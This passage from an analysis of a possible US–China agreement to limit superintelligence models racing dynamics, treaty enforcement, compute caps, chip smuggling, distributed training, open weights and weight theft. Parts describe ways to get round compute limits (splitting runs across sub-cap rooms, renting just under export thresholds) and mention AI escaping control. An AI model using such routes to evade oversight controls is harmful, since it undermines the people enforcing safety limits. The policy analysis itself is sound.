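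Both countries must also gain enough from an agreement. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an American proposal, accepts that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If such a deal were worth nothing to China instead of 3, China would build at any risk below 9%. Sharing the benefits would make China less willing to build. A deal worth 6 would lower the threshold to under 4%. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, takes as its model the bargain in which nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that gave up the bomb.

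Trust is the weakest of these conditions. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other is also constrained. The Associated Press reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and that China had already rejected slowing down. Katzke and Futerman themselves show how little suspicion is needed to undermine restraint. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that its own project will escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build the AI if Washington holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, going ahead looks safer.

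The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more than the danger. It argues that ignoring the risk is rational because a disaster would hurt everyone, while only the winner gets the prize. That doesn't follow, because the builder would suffer the disaster too. At a 50% chance of disaster, building alone is worth −45 in the example. Ignoring the risk makes sense only for a country that is sure its rival will build regardless. Two frightened governments could well end up in the situation the essay describes, but with the same payoffs they could also both choose not to build.

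Governments have taken such gambles before. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), another draft paper, describes how the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the air or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it had feared a German bomb, although Germany had surrendered more than two months before the test.

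### Penalties, and why they weaken near the end

An agreement can also move the line by punishing those who break it. A builder subtracts from its expected gain the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. In the example, a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of being caught cost it 5, so building pays only if 10 − 110p − 5 is greater than 3. The line falls from about 6% to about 2%. Other combinations give these results:

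| Chance of being caught | Building pays below (penalty 5) | Building pays below (penalty 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 2.7% | never |

If enforcement ensures that building superintelligence always leaves a government worse off, even a government certain that it is safe has a reason not to build it. Enforcement can therefore work on people who don't believe in the danger, which warnings can't do.

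The table assumes that a builder who is caught keeps whatever it has gained and is also penalized. Catching the builder before it finishes is much more effective, because it then gets the penalty and no prize. If the chance of that is 50% and the prize and penalty are both 10, a builder who sees no danger at all can expect 0 from breaking the rule, compared with 3 from keeping it. Catching the builder afterwards may achieve nothing, because a country with a decisive military advantage doesn't have to pay fines.

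Threats of future punishment lose force as AGI gets closer. Rivals who meet repeatedly can usually sustain cooperation because a rival that cheats now loses later benefits. But AGI arrives only once and ends the repeated interaction. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a policy and keep to it until AGI appears. If a country that hurries alone would make a net gain of 4 when AGI arrives, being careful must bring enough extra benefit in each earlier period to outweigh that gain. That advantage must be about 0.4 per period if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, 4 if the chance is 50%, and 36 if it is 90%.

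In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon reach a similar result for secret cheating. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some of it, but a state that cheats to be first must also expect to be caught, and that prospect deters less when little time remains for punishment. They suggest agreeing in advance that a state's conduct before AGI will affect what it receives afterwards, but a state that cheats and wins outright may be the one deciding who receives what. If these models are right, an agreement is easiest to keep while dangerous systems still look distant, which is also when governments see the least need for one.

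Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. His single-round game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage. Repeating the game, adding sudden "wonder weapons" and allowing a first strike all make it less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks to everyone's existence.

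### Disagreement about the danger

Two governments that want the same things can still disagree about whether to build if they estimate the risk differently. Suppose both have the payoffs in the example, but one puts the chance of disaster at 3% and the other at 12%. The first will build because it sincerely considers the rule overcautious. The second would keep the agreement if it were about 59% sure that the first would too, but it knows how low the first's estimate is and expects it to build. So the second builds as well, despite seeing a 12% chance of disaster.

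More actors make this worse. Philosophers call the problem the unilateralist's curse, a name from a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any member of a group can act alone and the act affects everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. Suppose twenty actors all want the same outcome and none is reckless. The true chance of disaster is 10%, so none of them should build. They estimate that chance independently, and their estimates are right on average, with a typical error of about two percentage points. Each actor then has about a 5% chance of guessing below the 6% line, so the chance that at least one does is 64%, the same as for twenty potential defectors at 5% each.

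Experts read the same research, so their estimates of the danger are not fully independent, which makes it less likely that one actor will be far more optimistic than the rest. But their estimates also vary widely, which makes such an optimist more likely. Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that each actor defer to the group, for instance by acting only if most of the others would. A binding rule requires this of actors who would not defer on their own, but the optimist has to accept the rule, and it believes the others are blocking something safe and valuable. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore prevent some defections that inspectors would be too late to stop.

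### A race between several teams

Most of these examples have two players who choose whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how careful developers will be once several are already racing. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity" toward each other. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

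The model then finds the levels of safety from which no team would gain by departing alone. When ability varies over twice the range of safety and enmity is one, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are less cautious when they have more competitors because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so the added risk matters less to it, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount. However, extra competitors can reduce the danger when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large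 field.

More surprisingly, a team that can see every team's ability will be only as careful as it can be while staying ahead. With enmity at one, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so this case is closer to the real industry than the one where nobody knows any team's ability. An article in Lawfare concludes that a truce makes more sense as a contest for a powerful military technology gets closer.

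This suggests that inspectors should report whether a country is keeping the rules and say as little as possible about how far its research has come. It doesn't count directly against inspections, because the teams in the model have no agreement to inspect. Enmity is probably easier to change than knowledge. Halving enmity lowers the five-team risk from 60% to 20% when the teams know nothing, and from 67% to 45% when they know everything.

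In the model, even an incomplete agreement has some value. If three of five developers left the race and the other two carried on, the risk with full knowledge would fall from 67% to 42%. That holds only if those who stay are no more reckless than those who leave, and Kurzweil objected to bans on the grounds that they would be more reckless. *IAEA Solution* criticises such models for being static, because nobody in them can make an offer, watch the response and reconsider.

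### What makes states keep treaties

No world police force makes governments keep their treaties, so the economist Scott Barrett has studied agreements that enforce themselves, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his 1994 model of environmental treaties, such an agreement can attract many members when cooperation adds little to what countries would do separately, but only a few when it would add a great deal. Each country would rather let the others cut pollution, and members can punish a deserter only by polluting more, which hurts them as well.

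An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem, since it needs the few countries able to build frontier systems more than it needs the other hundred and ninety. But Barrett found another difficulty in experiments he published with Astrid Dannenberg in 2012, in which groups of people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. They almost always succeeded when they knew exactly how much was enough, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it can escape control, and a ban on training above some number of FLOP is partly an attempt to replace that unknown threshold with a clear one.

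States keep most of their treaties, and some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They argued that states usually fall short because a text is ambiguous or a government lacks the means to carry it out. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that high compliance may only show that most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because nobody is tempted to break it, but the penalty must grow with the treaty's depth.

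By that standard, a ban on superintelligence would be among the deepest treaties ever written, so even perfect compliance with the voluntary pledges that AI companies have signed would be weak evidence that anyone would obey it. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 10, a government that sees no danger gives up 7 by complying, so it will comply only if the expected penalty is at least 7.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare when arms are so expensive. Their answer, as Katzke and Futerman present it, is that inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. Inspectors who come to confirm that an army lacks one weapon may learn where it keeps the others. If inspections would reveal too much, the country prefers an arms race.

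How hard this is depends on the technology. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe singled out two features: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply armies and economies already depend on it. AI in general does badly on both, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for all AI would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different because building it would need exceptionally large data centres and because nobody depends on it before it exists.

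The second point is sound, but the first is less certain. A very large data centre can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and it may also serve a company's customers or a defence ministry. Inspectors would need to learn what the chips are doing, which is what the owner wants to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI in separate buildings, and RAND recommends hardware that can prove compliance without revealing anything else. Both ideas would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. They also acknowledge that control would be harder if training became cheaper or were spread over many sites.

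### Governments are not single players

A treaty depends on ministries, provinces and companies to carry it out, and their interests differ from those of the leaders who signed it. A payoff table omits this by treating "China" as a single decision-maker. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. It relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. China has no such regulators. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party, and their campaigns to enforce technology rules follow the Party's priorities at the time.

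China might also violate a treaty that its leaders meant to keep, because local officials have their own reasons to protect AI companies. Their careers depend on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city could protect a prized AI laboratory in much the same way, by delaying inspections and softening test results.

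The leaders could also change their minds. China depends on foreign technology for its best chips, so losing that trade would hurt it. As its own chips improve, it has less to lose by leaving an agreement. A treaty that is in China's interest when it is signed may no longer be ten years later, unless it also provides something China still wants.

China could still keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civilian nuclear facilities even though the national regulator is not independent, and central control can be an advantage once the leadership cares about a rule. A treaty suited to these conditions would rely less on Chinese officials being independent and more on evidence that foreigners can check. It would also allow central inspectors to bypass local ones.

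American politics raises similar doubts. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, a later president may withdraw, and the companies that a ban would restrain are among the richest in the country. Sytsma and Moon found in their RAND study that a state without oversight of its own AI industry cannot credibly promise restraint, even when both rivals want it. A government that doesn't know what its companies are training can't prove that they have stopped. They recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits and compulsory incident reports. They also suggest that one rival might help pay for the other's oversight, since restraint depends on whichever country has more to lose from openness.

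## What would it take to build a powerful system outside the rules?

To build a forbidden system, a government or company that rejects a ban needs chips, electricity, data, training methods and people who know how to use them. Chips are the hardest of these to get, so most plans for stopping outsiders rely on controlling chips. Whether such a plan can work depends on how many chips it takes to build a dangerous system, and better training methods keep lowering that number.

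### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the best AI chips, largely in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

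A single company in this chain can cut off a chip designer. Huawei's chip unit and Biren, another Chinese designer, could both design advanced chips but had no factories to make them. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei's unit after the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and it suspended work for Biren in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Latest US sanctions strike strong blow to China’s GPU champions*.

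China has since built up a separate chip industry. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on technology policy, described its limits in a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huawei's best chip at the time roughly equalled an H100 on paper, but McGuire thought it did quite a bit worse in use, and he judged that Huawei was probably stuck with an older generation of manufacturing. He was defending a policy he had helped run, but he also granted that total computing power is what counts, and that a developer can make up for weaker chips, within reason, by using more of them. China could therefore exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP with chips that other countries can't withhold. Most other countries make no advanced chips, so an outsider there would have to buy, rent or smuggle them.

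### Power, data, methods and people

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Sixteen need about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. A thousand need 1.4 megawatts, and 100,000 need about 140 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Electricity therefore limits frontier projects but not small ones.

Text for basic training is plentiful, and nobody controls it. Material for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, is scarcer. According to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading developers pay a premium for the newest practice tasks, but vendors often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Companies now keep many of their training methods secret, but others learn of them from papers, blog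 posts, gossip and spies.

Skilled people are harder to replace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Money alone doesn't make up for a lack of skill. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and three of them have little to show for it. Its main example is Meta, which had never produced a leading general-purpose model despite its huge resources.

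AI may be making research skill less scarce. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. A developer outside the agreement with access to good models could use them for some of the same work.

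### How long would sixteen chips take?

If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, a thousand of them would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, would take about five years, or four with the slightly faster chip assumed earlier.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, or sixfold, sixteen chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP model much sooner:

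| Start of training | Time needed, threefold a year | Time needed, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 20 months | 10 months |
| In 3 years | 67 days | 8 days |
| In 5 years | 7 days | 6 hours |

A developer would do better to wait than to train for five years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better methods and chips. At the threefold rate, a developer with sixteen chips who waits eighteen months and then trains for eleven would finish in about two and a half years, half the five years it would take if they started today.

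Chips are also improving. By the measure in American export rules, one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips counts for more than three H100s, so a cap of sixteen H100s already allows fewer than five B300s.

### Where the two rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a standard formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from, and changed it so that each unit of size or text could count for more each year. They then fitted it to the results and found that the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a slightly less than threefold reduction per year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year. They measured only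 how well models predict text, and left out the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

The sixfold rate is newer and covers more abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training FLOP, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family use the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

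That number is very sensitive to small changes in k. The three Llama families taken separately give rates of about four, five and twenty, and the full range runs from one to fifty. At a rate of one, sixteen chips would still need five years however long their owner waited, while at fifty, one year of progress would cut the five years to five weeks.

Small developers also probably do not benefit fully from these gains. The older data imply that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale, and they estimated that untested ones added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest seems to come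 from innovations that help more as runs get larger. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, sixteen chips would still need seven months after five years of progress. But the largest transformers in those experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than sixteen H100s can handle, so the right rate for such an outsider is probably between 1.5-fold and 3-fold a year.

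A treaty might change that rate. Developers have had little reason to perfect small runs while they could do large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on computing, developers might find methods that make better and better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

Progress at the leading companies may also have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict a fixed set of computer code after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Since early 2026, the error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Scores on capability tests have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic and confidently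 ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. But both companies have enormous resources for experiments, so an outsider might not keep pace.

### Kaplan's figures

Until recently, people outside the industry could only guess how much computing power it took to train the best models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist with his own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in methods.

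At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months. The chips would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, which a mid-sized country could afford. Sixteen chips would take about 500 years today. After five years of progress, they would take two years at the threefold rate or 23 days at the sixfold rate.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more compute, and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the nearest dangerous capability may still need more compute than the headline figure.

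The final training run is also only part of the cost. Developers first run many experiments to find methods that work, which helps explain how a project can cost billions when its final run uses $300 million worth of chips. An outsider who already knows the methods can avoid much of the cost of experimenting, so Kaplan's figures are more worrying if the methods leak.

### Why a fixed limit loses force

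A limit of 10^24 FLOP restricts the computing used to train a model, but governments are worried about what the model can do. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in a little over four years. If it falls sixfold a year, that will take about two and a half years. A developer could then build the equivalent of a leading 2026 model, which the treaty was meant to prevent, without exceeding the limit.

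The compute used in a single training stage is also a poor guide to a model's capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor because companies had found other ways to improve their models. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'.

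One remedy is to keep lowering the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21, with a conference at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, negotiators would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 4 × 10^21 within five years. They would also have to lower the cap on unmonitored chips from sixteen H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

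That is why the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

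An outsider would ignore a research ban, but it would stop getting new papers and trained staff from everyone else and would have to find improvements with its own people and chips. This would hurt a small group badly and China much less. A ban would also severely restrict science, and outsiders could still use research that has already been published.

Measures of AI progress other than computing don't solve the problem of outsiders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining error. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that error. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models had nearly the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan would rather test finished models. A developer that rejects the rules won't publish its error rates or hand over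 its models for testing, but it still needs computing equipment that somebody has to make and sell.

### Can anyone keep chips from an outsider?

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got many through. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. A month later they described another network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

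The total number of AI chips smuggled into China is much less certain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A single developer with 140,000 H100s could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks, but the smuggled chips would have been divided among many buyers.

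Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had earlier advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Companies that could not buy the chips therefore rented them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

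A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply the chips to a data centre outside the United States if that centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other listed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also applies to chips already abroad if their operator starts to provide such access. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

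The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. WilmerHale also questions whether existing law gives the government this power, since officials had pressed Congress for a new law. The rule would do little to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a company could rent 750 H100s without triggering the limit and finish a run of that size in about 39 days. In nine months it could reach 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-R1 took. The rule is meant to slow Chinese companies at the frontier, and enforcing the draft treaty would require a far lower limit.

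US restrictions do seem to be slowing at least one Chinese developer. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to twelve months or more if it loses foreign computing entirely. The same person said that capacity inside China could not make up the loss and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Ukrainian report, GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

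These are early forecasts from anonymous sources, and Moonshot is already looking for computing in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. Even if the forecasts are right, a company that takes twelve months instead of six still releases its model. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that leading American developers have about sixteen times as much computing as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese rent. On past trends, that gives the Americans a lead of only about thirteen months. Withholding chips from a country like China therefore delays its developers, while a small country with no chip industry could be shut out for much longer.

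Growing supply will make chips harder to withhold from anyone. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Training across many sites

An outsider could also split one training run between many buildings. Large companies already do this over fast private links. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

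Training over the ordinary internet is harder because chips normally exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its corrections. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used such a method on machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute, six times the number of weights times the number of fragments, gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2026 an open network of participants trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion fragments, using roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the draft treaty's limit and 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

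These projects expose a weakness in a per-site cap. Sixty-three rooms with sixteen H100s apiece would hold just over 1,000 chips in total, and no room would exceed the cap. If the links between the rooms caused no delay, the chips could together finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Real links would slow the run, but a patient group might accept one that took several months. The American rule on remote access addresses this by counting together the chips in digitally linked data centres. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would first have to discover that the rooms were connected.

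## How do models built by rule-following developers reach others?

An outsider without the chips to train a frontier model may still get one that someone else trained. The developer may publish the weights, or a thief may copy them. The outsider may also query the finished model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In each case, the original developer may have followed every rule about training.

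### Published weights

Open weights are usually free to download. Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's cap on unmonitored chips, are far too few to train DeepSeek-R1 in a reasonable time, but they have enough memory to run it, and its weights have been public since January 2025.

The largest open models need many chips to run. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, recommended setups range from eight of Nvidia's newest chips to 64 or more accelerators. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can't load Kimi K3 unless the owner compresses it, which lowers its quality somewhat. A cap on unmonitored chips therefore also limits which models people can run in private.

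An outsider can use an open model without owning the hardware to run it, because any cloud company can host one. This is often cheaper than using a closed model. In one set of tests reported in Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable.

A company that runs its model as a service can watch how customers use it, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, neither it nor anyone else can recall the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

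### How far behind are open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lagged behind closed ones. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

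Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compares the length of the tasks models can finish. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

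| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| NDTV | AI Security Institute's estimate, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

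The difference between public and private tests is the most informative. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen, and open models seem to gain more from this than closed ones. If so, the shorter estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are too short.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. All these figures compare publicly available models, but the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so open models are further behind the best systems. Open models that run on modest hardware are further behind still. Tom's Hardware reports that in September the best open model overall scored three points below the top of another Artificial Analysis index, the best that fit on one server scored 10 below,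 and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 below.

The sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up. The AI Security Institute thinks their lag, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, has since shrunk. Epoch AI's average estimate has risen from three months in an earlier analysis to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around January 2025.

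Moonshot, DeepSeek and the others train their own models on thousands of chips, so none of these figures measures how long a closed model takes to leak. An agreement that stopped large training runs everywhere would also stop new open models, leaving outsiders with those already published. If only the American companies stopped, open developers could catch up within months and then pass them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

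Moonshot tried to publish a strong model without its most dangerous skill. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the general programming material. On a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the published version scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

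The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). So the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of hacking is understanding code, and a developer that wants a model that programs well probably can't filter that out. The method might work better for knowledge that ordinary users don't need, such as how to grow a dangerous virus.

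Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a real commitment, but the limit rises each time a closed model gets better at hacking, so Moonshot can then publish a better one and still keep its word. Beijing may set a firmer limit. The Indian Express reports that in the same month China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that look for security flaws.

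### Theft

A thief could get a model as soon as it is trained, even if its owner never meant to release it. The thief would need to break in or bribe someone rather than train a model, but would still need chips to run the stolen copy. The owner can't get the copy back and may never learn that it exists.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, is the main study of model theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to compromising hardware suppliers, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The researchers thought that reaching the fifth level would take years of work and far more investment. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its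 security for a new model to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, but said that the most sophisticated state attackers were outside the scope of these measures.

Limiting outgoing traffic is a useful defence against theft because model weights are such large files. The weights of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about two weeks, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Nevo and colleagues also recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

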